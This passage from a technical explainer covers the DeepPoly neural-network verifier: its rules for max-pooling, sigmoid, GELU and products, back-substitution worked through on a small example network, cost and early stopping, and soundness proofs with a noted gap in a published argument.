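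The gap is now 0.055, less than a fifth of DeepPoly's, but the concrete upper bound is looser. DeepPoly's lines meet the curve at the ends of the range, so $l_i$ and $u_i$ can be exact. The new upper line reaches 0.935 at $x_j = 2$, and under the invariant DeepPoly would have to store that as $u_i$ instead of 0.881. This is the same trade-off as storing $-1$ for a ReLU.

Later verifiers mostly accept this trade-off, or drop the invariant and keep all four bounds separately. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) bounds the sigmoid with lines that touch the curve and can rotate around it. A line's slope determines where it touches the curve and therefore its offset, so an optimiser has only one number to tune per line.

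### Max-pooling

Max-pooling has several inputs, $x_i \leftarrow \max_{j \in J} x_j$, and its rule has two cases.

If the lower bound of one input $x_k$ is greater than the upper bounds of all the others, $x_k$ is always the maximum. DeepPoly then sets $L_i = U_i = x_k$, $l_i = l_k$ and $u_i = u_k$, which is exact.

Otherwise DeepPoly picks the input $x_k$ with the largest lower bound and sets

$$L_i = x_k, \qquad l_i = l_k, \qquad U_i = u_i = \max_{j \in J} u_j.$$

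The lower constraint is valid because the maximum of a set is at least as large as every member. The upper constraint is a constant.

For example, let $x_1$ range over $[-1, 2]$ and $x_2$ over $[0, 1]$. Either could be larger, so DeepPoly takes the input with the higher lower bound, $x_2$, and records $x_2 \le x_i \le 2$ with concrete bounds $[0, 2]$. If $x_2$ ranged over $[3, 4]$ instead, it would always be larger, and DeepPoly would record $x_i = x_2$ with bounds $[3, 4]$.

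The constant upper bound does not depend on the inputs. In the first example, the maximum is at most 1 when $x_1 = -1$, but DeepPoly still allows 2. This matters if $x_1$ also affects a later neuron by another route. If that neuron computes $x_i - x_1$, its largest true value is 2, at $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1$. The verifier instead gets the upper bound $2 - x_1$, which can be as high as 3, because the upper constraint on $x_i$ has no $x_1$ term to cancel any of the $-x_1$.

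A sloped upper constraint fixes this at almost no cost. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, take the input $x_p$ with the largest upper bound and the second-largest upper bound $u_q$, and use

$$U_i = u_q + \frac{u_p - u_q}{u_p - l_p}\,(x_p - l_p).$$

This line rises from $u_q$ to $u_p$ as $x_p$ increases from its lower bound to its upper bound, so it never exceeds DeepPoly's constant bound. In the example, the line is $1 + \tfrac13(x_1 + 1)$, which gives an exact upper bound of 2 on $x_i - x_1$. For the lower constraint, they choose the input whose range has the highest midpoint, while DeepPoly chooses the input with the highest lower bound.

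DeepPoly's max-pooling rule is cruder than its ReLU rule, as we can see by applying it to a ReLU, which is the maximum of $x_j$ and the constant 0. For $x_j$ in $[-1, 2]$, the max-pooling rule would give $0 \le x_i \le 2$, no better than an interval. The sloped rule of Xiao and colleagues gives $x_j \le x_i \le \tfrac23(x_j + 1)$, exactly the same bounds as DeepPoly's ReLU rule. The two rules also choose the lower line in the same way, since the midpoint of $[l, u]$ is positive exactly when $u > -l$.

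In experiments on image classifiers, Xiao and colleagues certified radii up to 62.17% larger than DeepPoly's. They chose an upper constraint that minimises the volume for a ReLU and the max-pooling after it taken together. Two years earlier, *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) had derived the max-pooling constraints that enclose the smallest volume for a single neuron, and noted that DeepPoly's do not. Xiao and colleagues certified radii up to 49.26% larger than those constraints did.

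### What a new operation needs

Adding an operation to DeepPoly requires only the same four outputs for back-substitution: two linear constraints that hold over the whole input range, and two concrete bounds that satisfy the domain invariant.

Applying the sigmoid's rule to GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, can make even the concrete bounds wrong. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) points out that GELU decreases to a minimum at a negative input and then rises. On $[-1, 2]$, its value at the left end is about $-0.159$, but its lowest value is about $-0.170$, near $x = -0.75$, so bounds computed only from the ends would leave out outputs the network can produce.

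Kern and colleagues give a recipe that works for almost any function $f$ of one input. Choose any slope $m$, then find how far the line $mx$ has to move to clear the graph:

$$U_i = m\,x_j + \max_{x \in [l, u]} \bigl(f(x) - m x\bigr).$$

The lower constraint uses the minimum. Both constraints are valid for any slope, so an optimiser can change $m$ without a new soundness proof. For sigmoid, tanh and a few others, the maximum and minimum can occur only at the ends of the range or at points where the curve's slope equals $m$, which a formula gives. For the shifted sigmoid lines above, $m = 0.204$ and these points are at about $\pm 0.917$. For GELU and other functions with no such formula, the method first encloses the curve between two sets of short straight segments and works with those.

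This took 154 lines of code, against 1,340 for the hand-made rules in α-CROWN that cover the same functions. It also proved more. On 100 MNIST images and a network with GELU, the initial lines certified 72 images and α-CROWN's certified 64. After both methods tuned their slopes, the counts were 75 and 70. For Mish, another smooth activation, the tuned counts were 66 and 6. It is slow to start, though: computing the initial GELU bounds for all the images took 647 seconds, compared with 6.7 for α-CROWN. (There is also a more automated route: Gu, Singh and Singh (2025), in *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, had language models write DeepPoly rules and a solver check them.)

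Products of two varying quantities are harder, because the graph is now a surface and the verifier needs planes instead of lines. The easiest case is a weight that isn't known exactly. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) considers an attacker who flips bits in the memory that stores a weight. Running DeepPoly separately for every possible flip would take far too long, so the method replaces the weight by an interval $[w_l, w_u]$ that covers many flips at once. Let $x_k$ be the ReLU output that the weight multiplies. When $w_l \ge 0$, the entry for the product is

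$$L = w_l L_k, \qquad U = w_u U_k, \qquad l = w_l\, l_k, \qquad u = w_u\, u_k.$$

If the weight is never positive, $L_k$ and $U_k$ swap places, as do $l_k$ and $u_k$. If its sign is uncertain, both constraints use $U_k$ and both concrete bounds use $u_k$.

With a weight between 0.5 and 1 and the ReLU from earlier, the lower constraint is $0.5x_j$ and the lowest stored output is $-0.5$. Bounding the ReLU first and then multiplying by every possible weight would give $-1$. The joint rule is tighter because a real ReLU output is never negative, so the smallest weight always gives the smallest product.

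LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, multiply a sigmoid by a tanh. Ryou and colleagues bounded the resulting surface between two planes by sampling points on it and fitting each plane by linear programming. The surface can cross a plane between the sampled points, so the verifier then has to check for this and shift the plane. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, fit both planes together, minimising a mix of the volume and the surface area of the solid between them. The volume is simple to calculate because it equals the area of the input rectangle times the gap between the planes at its centre. They then use DeepPoly's back-substitution unchanged.

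The networks behind language models are called transformers (no relation to abstract transformers), and their attention layers multiply pairs of neurons directly. For $x$ in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, the product $xy$ has two natural upper planes:

$$P_1 = u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, \qquad P_2 = l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y.$$

The first upper plane follows from multiplying out $(x - l_x)(u_y - y) \ge 0$, and the second from $(u_x - x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$. The same method gives two lower planes. With $x$ in $[-1, 2]$ and $y$ in $[0, 1]$, the upper planes are $x - y + 1$ and $2y$. At $(2, 0)$ the product is 0, so the second plane is exact, while the first gives 3. At $(-1, 1)$ the product is $-1$, so the first plane is exact, while the second gives 2.

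An earlier verifier always used $P_1$. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, noticed that the smaller of the two planes equals $P_1 - \max(0, P_1 - P_2)$, which contains a ReLU. Replacing that ReLU with its lower line $\lambda(P_1 - P_2)$ gives $P_1$ when $\lambda = 0$, $P_2$ when $\lambda = 1$, and a weighted average of the two for values in between. The plane can therefore be chosen by choosing $\lambda$, as for any other ReLU, and one version of their method does this with DeepPoly's area rule.

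The rule requires a range for $P_1 - P_2$. The intervals for $x$ and $y$ alone always give a range from $-w$ to $w$, where $w$ is the product of the two interval widths, so the two areas tie. In the example, the range is $[-3, 3]$. The rule is useful only if the verifier finds a tighter range, which back-substitution can do when $x$ and $y$ depend on the same inputs.

On sentiment classifiers with six layers, the area rule certified radii up to 1.8 times the earlier verifier's, and tuning $\lambda$ by gradient descent raised that to 3.6 times. The difference was small with a single layer. In a few cases the area rule did worse than always using $P_1$, as Liu and colleagues had expected of a heuristic. The tuned version did worse only once in 1,400 tasks.

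## How does back-substitution compute a neuron's range?

For an affine neuron $x_i \leftarrow v + \sum_{j<i} w_j x_j$, the affine transformer stores the network's own expression on both sides:

$$L_i = U_i = v + \sum_{j<i} w_j x_j.$$

The concrete bounds take more work to compute. For $x_7 \leftarrow x_5 + x_6$ in the running example, intervals gave $[0, 4]$, but $x_7$ cannot reach 4, because $x_5$ is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and $x_6$ is then 0. Back-substitution gets $[0, 3]$ by rewriting $x_5 + x_6$ in terms of $x_3$ and $x_4$, then in terms of the inputs, and inserting the input ranges only at the end.

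### The algorithm

To find the lower bound $l_i$ of an affine neuron:

1. Start with the expression $L_i$.
2. Replace each neuron $x_j$ in the expression by one of its symbolic constraints. If its coefficient is positive, use $L_j$. If its coefficient is negative, use $U_j$.
3. Multiply out and combine the terms, so that each neuron appears once.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no neurons are left. The remaining constant is $l_i$.

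The computation of the upper bound $u_i$ starts with $U_i$ and reverses the choice in step 2, using $U_j$ for a positive coefficient and $L_j$ for a negative one.

The sign rule is needed because subtracting a larger number leaves a smaller result. To find how low $x_5 - x_6$ can go, the verifier needs a lower bound on $x_5$ and an upper bound on $x_6$. Singh and colleagues write one round of substitution as a single formula. If the current expression is $v + \sum_j w_j x_j$, the next one is

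$$v + \sum_j \bigl(\max(0, w_j)\, L_j + \min(w_j, 0)\, U_j\bigr).$$

In each term, one of the two factors is zero, so only one constraint contributes. The loop ends at the inputs, whose symbolic constraints are constants.

Much of the precision comes from combining like terms in step 3. For example, substituting $x_7 = x_5 + x_6$ and $x_8 = x_5 - x_6$ into $x_7 + 0.5x_8$ produces both $+x_6$ and $-0.5x_6$. These combine to $+0.5x_6$, so an upper bound uses $U_6$ once, with weight 0.5. If the verifier bounded the two terms separately, it would use $U_6$ for the first and $L_6$ for the second, as if $x_6$ could take both values at once.

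### The twelve-variable network in full

Both inputs range over $[-1, 1]$. The first affine layer's expressions already refer to the inputs, so they need only one round of substitution. This gives $x_3$ and $x_4$ the range $[-2, 2]$, the same as interval arithmetic gives.

For the two unstable ReLUs after them, the area rule gives

$$0 \le x_5 \le 0.5x_3 + 1, \qquad 0 \le x_6 \le 0.5x_4 + 1.$$

The second affine layer is the first place where substituting back makes a difference. For $x_7$, both coefficients are positive, so the lower bound is $L_5 + L_6 = 0$. The upper bound goes

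$$
\begin{aligned}
x_7 &\le x_5 + x_6\\
&\le (0.5x_3 + 1) + (0.5x_4 + 1) = 0.5x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 2\\
&= 0.5(x_1 + x_2) + 0.5(x_1 - x_2) + 2 = x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.
\end{aligned}
$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel in the last line, which is why the result is 3 and not 4. For $x_8 = x_5 - x_6$, the negative coefficient makes each bound use a constraint from each side:

$$
\begin{aligned}
x_8 &\ge L_5 - U_6 = -0.5x_4 - 1 = -0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 1 \;\ge\; -2,\\
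x_8 &\le U_5 - L_6 = 0.5x_3 + 1 = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1 \;\le\; 2.
\end{aligned}
$$

So $x_7$ lies in $[0, 3]$ and $x_8$ in $[-2, 2]$. The ReLU on $x_7$ is stable, so DeepPoly records $x_9 = x_7$ exactly. The ReLU on $x_8$ is unstable, so DeepPoly records the bounds $0 \le x_{10} \le 0.5x_8 + 1$.

For the output $x_{11} = x_9 + x_{10} + 1$, the lower bound is short. Replacing $x_9$ by $x_7$ and $x_{10}$ by 0 leaves $x_7 + 1$, which becomes $x_5 + x_6 + 1$ and then 1. The upper bound passes through every layer:

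$$
\begin{aligned}
x_{11} &\le x_9 + x_{10} + 1\\
&\le x_7 + 0.5x_8 + 2\\
&= 1.5x_5 + 0.5x_6 + 2\\
&\le 0.75x_3 + 0.25x_4 + 4\\
&= x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 4 \;\le\; 5.5.
\end{aligned}
$$

The other output is $x_{12} = x_{10}$, with lower bound 0. Its upper expression is $0.5x_8 + 1$, which becomes $0.5x_5 - 0.5x_6 + 1$. Because $x_6$ has a negative coefficient, its lower constraint, 0, replaces it and the term drops out. Substituting for $x_5$ gives $0.25x_3 + 1.5$, or $0.25x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 1.5$, which is at most 2. The outputs therefore lie in $[1, 5.5]$ and $[0, 2]$.

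### Why the property becomes another neuron

Subtracting the two output ranges gives $[1 - 2,\ 5.5 - 0] = [-1, 5.5]$, so the ranges alone can't prove that the network always predicts class 1.

DeepPoly instead treats the difference $x_{13} \leftarrow x_{11} - x_{12}$ like any other affine neuron. The first substitution cancels $x_{10}$ and leaves $x_9 + 1$, which becomes $x_7 + 1$ and then $x_5 + x_6 + 1$. The lower bound is 1. The upper bound is $0.5x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 3 = x_1 + 3$, which is at most 4. So $x_{13}$ lies in $[1, 4]$, which proves the property.

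The verifier has to subtract before it replaces $x_{10}$. Suppose it instead carries each output back to the inputs and then subtracts. The lower expression for $x_{11}$ is the constant 1, and the upper expression for $x_{12}$ is $0.25x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 1.5$. Their difference is $-0.5 - 0.25x_1 - 0.25x_2$, which can be as low as $-1$, no better than subtracting the intervals. The $x_{10}$ terms can't cancel because the verifier has already replaced $x_{10}$ with its lower bound in one expression and its upper bound in the other.

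With more than two classes, the verifier adds one difference neuron for each class other than the expected one. If the user wants to know that the class never changes but doesn't specify the class, the verifier can try each one in turn. In the small network, it would try $x_{12} - x_{11}$ if the proof for $x_{11} - x_{12}$ had failed.

The same method works for any property that is a linear inequality over the outputs. Kern and colleagues write the property as $a^{\top} y \le d$, where $y$ is the vector of outputs, and start back-substitution directly from $a^{\top} y - d$. If the upper bound on this expression is zero or less, the property holds. For example, DeepPoly proves that $x_{11}$ never exceeds 6, because the upper bound on $x_{11} - 6$ is $-0.5$. The largest value that $x_{11}$ reaches is 5, but DeepPoly can't prove that $x_{11}$ never exceeds 5, because the upper bound on $x_{11}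 - 5$ is $0.5$.

A proof needs only the lower bound of $x_{13}$. A verifier that only has to return yes or no can therefore skip the upper bound of 4. It can also skip the separate ranges of $x_{11}$ and $x_{12}$, since no ReLU comes after them.

### The same procedure as matrix products

Implementations handle a whole layer at once. They put the coefficients of the layer's expressions in a matrix $A$, with one row for each neuron being bounded and one column for each neuron in the layer that the expressions currently refer to. The constants go in a vector $c$. If $z$ is the vector of neurons in the layer being referred to, the expressions are $Az + c$.

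To go back through an affine layer $z = Wz' + b$, substitute and collect terms:

$$Az + c = (AW)\,z' + (Ab + c).$$

This step is exact, and lower and upper bounds use the same formula.

Going back through a layer of ReLUs requires the sign rule. Write the lower lines of the whole layer as $D_L z' + d_L$ and the upper lines as $D_U z' + d_U$. Since each ReLU has a single input, $D_L$ and $D_U$ are diagonal matrices holding the slopes. Split $A$ into its positive part $A_+ = \max(0, A)$ and its negative part $A_- = \min(0, A)$, entry by entry. For lower bounds,

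$$Az + c \;\ge\; (A_+ D_L + A_- D_U)\,z' + (A_+ d_L + A_- d_U + c).$$

For upper bounds, exchange the subscripts $L$ and $U$.

Applied to the upper bounds of $x_{11}$ and $x_{12}$ together, this reproduces the calculation above. The top row of each matrix belongs to $x_{11}$ and the bottom row to $x_{12}$:

$$
\underset{x_9,\,x_{10}}{\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}}
\to
\underset{x_7,\,x_8}{\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}}
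\to
\underset{x_5,\,x_6}{\begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & -0.5\end{pmatrix}}
\to
\underset{x_3,\,x_4}{\begin{pmatrix}0.75 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0\end{pmatrix}}
\to
\underset{x_1,\,x_2}{\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.25 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}}
$$

The constants go from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$ at the later ReLU layer and to $(4, 1.5)$ at the earlier one. The only negative entry, $-0.5$, multiplies the lower line of $x_6$, which is 0, so its term is 0.

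In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) published the same backward recursion, under the name CROWN, shortly before DeepPoly appeared. They describe it with matrices and norms instead of abstract domains. They note that the older Fast-Lin method is the special case in which the two lines of every ReLU have the same slope. The sign of a coefficient then affects only the constant, so one coefficient matrix gives both the lower and upper bounds. With DeepPoly's different slopes, the verifier needs two matrices.

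Convolutional layers make most of these matrices sparse. A neuron behind a $3 \times 3$ filter depends on a $3 \times 3$ patch of the previous layer, across all its channels. If that layer uses $2 \times 2$ filters, the neuron depends on a $4 \times 4$ patch of the layer before it. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) calculate these patches in advance and multiply only the entries inside them. The network's architecture determines which entries can be nonzero, regardless of its weights or the image, so a 2026 system by Singh and colleagues works out the pattern once per architecture and reuses the resulting program. This reuse let DeepPoly finish on networks with millions of neurons.

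In residual networks, a layer's output can skip past several others, so the order of substitution needs more care. If an expression contains both a late neuron and an early neuron that feeds it, replacing both at once can lose a cancellation between them. Müller and colleagues substitute backward through each branch separately until they reach the layer where the branches split, then add the two sets of coefficients there.

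### From expressions to numbers

At the input layer, each row of $A$ is a vector $a$ of coefficients, and the expression is $a^{\top}x + c$. If the inputs fill a box with lower corner $l$ and upper corner $u$, its extreme values are

$$a_+^{\top}\, l + a_-^{\top}\, u + c \quad\text{and}\quad a_+^{\top}\, u + a_-^{\top}\, l + c.$$

This is the sign rule again, with numbers in place of constraints, and it is what the scalar algorithm does in its last round.

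Other input regions need a different last step. An $L_p$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x_0$ contains every $x$ with $\|x - x_0\|_p \le \varepsilon$. Over this ball, the linear expression has the extreme values

$$a^{\top} x_0 + c \;\pm\; \varepsilon\,\|a\|_q, \qquad \text{where } \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1.$$

Zhang and colleagues proved this for their bounds, and it follows from Hölder's inequality. For the $L_\infty$ ball, $q$ is 1, so $\|a\|_q$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and the formula matches the one for a box. For the Euclidean ball, $p$ and $q$ are both 2.

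For example, suppose that the two inputs of the running network lie in a disc of radius 1 around the origin instead of a square. The expression $x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 4$ is still an upper bound on $x_{11}$, because the disc lies inside the square. Its coefficient vector has Euclidean length $\sqrt{1.25} \approx 1.12$, so the bound falls from 5.5 to 5.12. Using the disc from the first layer onwards lowers the bound further, to 4.24, because the range of $x_3$ shrinks to about $[-1.41, 1.41]$, which tightens the upper line of its ReLU and therefore the bounds in later layers.

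If several inputs vary together for a shared reason, a verifier can sometimes treat that shared cause as the input and back-substitute to it. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) verifies a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. Fading rotates every received symbol by the same unknown angle. Giving each symbol its own interval would let the symbols rotate independently, so the method adds a linear layer before the network, and this layer's only inputs are the two coordinates of the shared rotation. The verifier then starts from bounds on two numbers instead of two per symbol. On the largest model, the median bound on the reconstruction error fell from 0.46 to 0.27. These experiments used α-CROWN, but the added layer is affine, so DeepPoly could handle it in the same way.

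### What the passes cost

For a single neuron, going back through one affine layer means multiplying a row of at most $n_{\max}$ coefficients by a matrix with at most $n_{\max}^2$ entries. Over $L$ layers, this takes $O(n_{\max}^2 \cdot L)$ operations, as mentioned earlier. The ReLU layers add little computation because their matrices are diagonal.

DeepPoly must compute ranges one layer at a time, because a single backward pass from the output would need constraints that don't exist yet. The upper line of $x_{10}$ depends on $l_8$ and $u_8$. Finding those bounds takes a backward pass from $x_8$, which uses the upper lines of $x_5$ and $x_6$, and those lines depend on the ranges of $x_3$ and $x_4$. DeepPoly therefore moves forward one layer, substitutes back to the input layer to compute that layer's ranges, writes down the constraints for the next ReLUs, and repeats.

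Back-substitution runs once from each of the network's $n$ affine layers, which have up to $N$ neurons each. Zhong and colleagues count $O(N^3)$ operations to substitute a whole layer back through one earlier affine layer, and $O(k \cdot N^3)$ to substitute the $k$-th affine layer back to the input. Adding up the layers gives $O(n^2 \cdot N^3)$. Doubling the depth therefore roughly quadruples the work, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight.

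Suppose a network has ten affine layers, each with 500 inputs and 500 outputs. The passes cross earlier affine layers $0 + 1 + \dots + 9 = 45$ times. Each crossing multiplies two $500 \times 500$ matrices, which takes 125 million multiplications, and the verifier does this once for the lower bounds and once for the upper. The total is about 11 billion multiplications, compared with 2.5 million to run the network on one image. On an 18-layer residual network, Zhong and colleagues found that DeepPoly's original CPU version took about 40 hours for one image.

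The matrix products resemble those in backpropagation, which computes gradients during training and also works backwards through the weights. But backpropagation usually starts only from the last layer, which often has just a few neurons, while back-substitution also has to start from the hidden layers, which can be thousands of times wider. Müller and colleagues give this as one reason why back-substitution takes so much more computation.

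The verifier could save time by reusing bounds from earlier passes. By the time it reaches $x_{11}$, it has already computed $x_7 \le x_1 + 2$ and $x_8 \le 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$. Substituting these into $x_7 + 0.5x_8 + 2$ gives $1.25x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 4.5$, which is at most 6. This bound is looser than the 5.5 from going layer by layer, because substituting directly misses the partial cancellation of $x_6$ described earlier.

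Zhong and colleagues use such jumps across blocks of several layers. Storing DeepPoly's intermediate expressions and reusing them for later layers can reduce precision. *ReuseCert*, a certifier that does this, was faster than DeepPoly on 24 of 32 networks in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, but its average precision was 53%, against DeepPoly's 74%. SkipPoly, a variant from the same paper that refers two layers back at each step instead of one, matched DeepPoly's precision on all 32 networks and was at least as fast on 16.

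### Stopping early

To save time, Singh and colleagues suggest stopping at an earlier layer and using its stored bounds, or back-substituting all the way to the input for only some neurons.

Whether stopping early loses anything depends on the expression. Here are the upper bounds on $x_{11}$ and $x_{13}$ that the verifier would get by stopping at each layer of the running example:

| Stop at | Expression for $x_{11}$ | Bound | Expression for $x_{13}$ | Bound |
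|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_9, x_{10}$ | $x_9 + x_{10} + 1$ | 6 | $x_9 + 1$ | 4 |
| $x_7, x_8$ | $x_7 + 0.5x_8 + 2$ | 6 | $x_7 + 1$ | 4 |
| $x_5, x_6$ | $1.5x_5 + 0.5x_6 + 2$ | 6 | $x_5 + x_6 + 1$ | 5 |
| $x_3, x_4$ | $0.75x_3 + 0.25x_4 + 4$ | 6 | $0.5x_3 + 0.5x_4 + 3$ | 5 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | $x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 4$ | 5.5 | $x_1 + 3$ | 4 |

For $x_{11}$, the first four stopping points all give 6, and only the last step tightens the bound. For $x_{13}$, the first stopping point already gives the best bound, which loosens halfway back and recovers at the inputs. A further step of substitution can loosen a bound because the stored range of $x_7$, $[0, 3]$, was itself computed by substituting all the way back to the inputs. Replacing $x_7$ by $x_5 + x_6$ loses that precision until the substitution reaches the inputs again. For this reason, the version of the algorithm described by Müller and colleagues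 computes a candidate bound at every layer and keeps the tightest one.

The lower bound on $x_{13}$, which determines whether the proof succeeds, is already 1 in the first row of the table. A verifier that checked each candidate bound after computing it could stop at that row.

Hidden neurons allow a similar shortcut that doesn't loosen the final ranges. Once a candidate shows that a neuron is never negative or never positive, the constraints of the ReLU after it are exact and a tighter range can't improve them. In the running example, $x_5$ and $x_6$ are never negative, so $x_7 \ge 0$ and the verifier can stop there. It stores the range $[0, 4]$ instead of $[0, 3]$, but it still records $x_9 = x_7$, so the final ranges of $x_{11}$, $x_{12}$ and $x_{13}$ don't change. Müller and colleagues first run a fast interval analysis to find as many stable ReLUs as possible, then drop further neurons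 from the matrix as soon as a candidate shows that their ReLUs are stable too. In the worst case, no neuron can be dropped early and the verifier does all the usual work.

Stopping every pass after a fixed number of layers gives less predictable results. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* tested every possible stopping depth on the same 32 networks. Substituting back through even one layer proved nothing extra on some networks, while on others precision kept improving all the way to the input. Stopping where precision levelled off made the analysis up to 139 times faster with no loss of precision, but that point couldn't be predicted from how a network had been trained.

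## Why are the bounds always valid?

DeepPoly's proofs about a network are valid only if no input in the box can push a neuron outside its stored range. Singh and colleagues prove this for each operation separately, assuming exact real arithmetic, so it holds for any network built from those operations. Rounding errors need a separate argument.

Suppose that the verifier has an abstract element $a$ for the variables $x_1$ to $x_{i-1}$, and that the next line of the program is $x_i \leftarrow f(x)$. The transformer returns a new element $a'$ that also covers $x_i$. It has two obligations:

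- Soundness: $T_f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(a')$. If a point satisfies the old constraints, then running the real operation on it gives a point that satisfies the new ones.
- Invariant: $\gamma(a') \subseteq [l_1, u_1] \times \dots \times [l_i, u_i]$. If a point satisfies the new constraints, then it lies within the new concrete bounds.

The soundness proofs depend on the invariant because DeepPoly's linear bounds on a ReLU are correct only while the ReLU's input stays in its stored range, which the invariant for $a$ guarantees. The proof for each step can therefore assume that $a$ satisfies the invariant, and must show that $a'$ does too.

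### What to check for one new neuron

The transformer copies the earlier entries unchanged, so only the entry for $x_i$ needs checking. (Gu and colleagues point out that ConstraintFlow leaves the copying out altogether and describes only the neuron that changes.)

Soundness requires that for every $x$ in $\gamma(a)$,

$$L_i(x) \le f(x) \le U_i(x).$$

The invariant concerns more points. Here $x_i$ can be any number between $L_i(x)$ and $U_i(x)$, whether or not $f$ would ever return it, and all these numbers must lie in $[l_i, u_i]$. The lowest of them is $L_i(x)$ and the highest is $U_i(x)$, so the condition is

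$$l_i \le L_i(x) \quad\text{and}\quad U_i(x) \le u_i.$$

The symbolic constraints must enclose the function, and the concrete bounds must enclose the symbolic constraints, not just the function.

### ReLU

As before, $l$ and $u$ without subscripts are the stored bounds of the input $x_j$. If $u \le 0$, then $x_j \le 0$ everywhere in $\gamma(a)$, so the output is always 0, which is what DeepPoly records. If $l \ge 0$, then $x_j \ge 0$ everywhere in $\gamma(a)$ and the output is always $x_j$. Both obligations hold immediately in these cases.

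For an unstable ReLU, soundness follows from a lemma. If $l < 0 < u$, $l \le x \le u$ and $0 \le \lambda \le 1$, then

$$\lambda x \;\le\; \max(0, x) \;\le\; \frac{u(x - l)}{u - l}.$$

The left inequality holds because $\lambda x$ is at most 0 when $x$ is negative and at most $x$ otherwise. For the right inequality, suppose first that $x$ is negative. The middle term is then 0, and the right side is at least 0 because $x \ge l$.

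When $x$ is zero or positive, the middle term is $x$. To compare it with the right side, multiply both by $u - l$, which is positive:

$$x(u - l) \le u(x - l) \iff -lx \le -lu \iff x \le u.$$

The last step divides by $-l$, which is also positive, and $x \le u$ is one of the assumptions.

The upper bound is guaranteed to hold only when $x_j$ lies between both ends of its stored range. For example, on $[-1, 2]$ the upper line is $\tfrac23(x + 1)$. This line gives about 2.67 at $x = 3$, where the ReLU returns 3, and about $-0.67$ at $x = -2$, where the ReLU returns 0. So if $\gamma(a)$ contained a point with $x_j$ outside its stored range, the new constraints could exclude the correct output.

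The lower bound holds for every $x$ when its slope $\lambda$ is in $[0, 1]$. A slope above 1 puts the line above the ReLU at $u$, and a negative slope puts it above the ReLU at $l$. Since the lemma covers every slope in $[0, 1]$, α-CROWN can tune $\lambda$ within that range without a new soundness proof for each value.

Both lines have nonnegative slopes, so over $[l, u]$ the lower line is lowest at $l$, where it equals $\lambda l$, and the upper line is highest at $u$, where it equals $u$. DeepPoly stores exactly these two numbers as the bounds, so the invariant holds.

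### How a tighter stored bound breaks the proof

As explained earlier, DeepPoly can't store 0 as the lower bound of an unstable ReLU when $\lambda = 1$. The proof for a stable ReLU shows which step would fail. Take an input $x_1$ in $[-1, 2]$ and two ReLUs in a row, $x_2 \leftarrow \max(0, x_1)$ and $x_3 \leftarrow \max(0, x_2)$. For the first, DeepPoly uses the constraints

$$x_1 \le x_2 \le \tfrac23(x_1 + 1).$$

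These allow the point $(-1, -1)$. The proof for a stable ReLU uses $l_2 \ge 0$ to conclude that $x_2 \ge 0$, but with a stored bound of $l_2 = 0$, that conclusion is false at this point. The transformer would record $x_3 = x_2$ and exclude the correct output, 0.

With $l_2 = -1$ the second ReLU counts as unstable, and its lower and upper lines both make room for an output of 0.

### Sigmoid and tanh

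Let $g$ be the sigmoid or tanh. As explained earlier, its slope anywhere in $[l, u]$ is at least $s = \min(g'(l), g'(u))$. Integrating this inequality proves that the lines of slope $s$ are valid. For the lower one, which starts from the left end of the curve,

$$g(l) + s(x_j - l) = g(l) + \int_l^{x_j} s\,d\xi \;\le\; g(l) + \int_l^{x_j} g'(\xi)\,d\xi = g(x_j).$$

The upper line starts from the right end, and the same argument runs in the other direction:

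$$g(u) - s(u - x_j) = g(u) - \int_{x_j}^{u} s\,d\xi \;\ge\; g(u) - \int_{x_j}^{u} g'(\xi)\,d\xi = g(x_j).$$

The chord is a valid lower line on a positive range, where $g$ is concave, and a valid upper line on a negative range, where $g$ is convex. If $l = u$, the output is the constant $g(l)$ and the bounds hold trivially. The transformer is therefore sound.

The published proof of the invariant has a gap. Singh and colleagues note that $l \le x_j \le u$ and that $g$ is increasing, and conclude that

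$$g(l) \le x_i \le g(u), \qquad\text{using } x_i = g(x_j).$$

But the abstract element contains only the two linear constraints, not the equation $x_i = g(x_j)$, so it allows many other values of $x_i$. For the sigmoid on $[-1, 2]$, the constraints allow $x_i = 0.6$ at $x_j = 0$, although the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. The published argument doesn't cover this case. Singh and colleagues remark a few paragraphs earlier, in their soundness proof for the same rule, that the new element has dropped the equation.

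The gap matters because the argument never uses the lines, so it would also apply to lines for which the invariant is false. The tighter sigmoid lines described earlier, both with slope 0.204, are an example. At $x_j = 2$ they allow $x_i = 0.9$, but $g(2)$ is about 0.881. The published argument would still give $x_i \le 0.881$. It would also justify storing 0 for a ReLU with $\lambda = 1$, which Singh and colleagues rule out.

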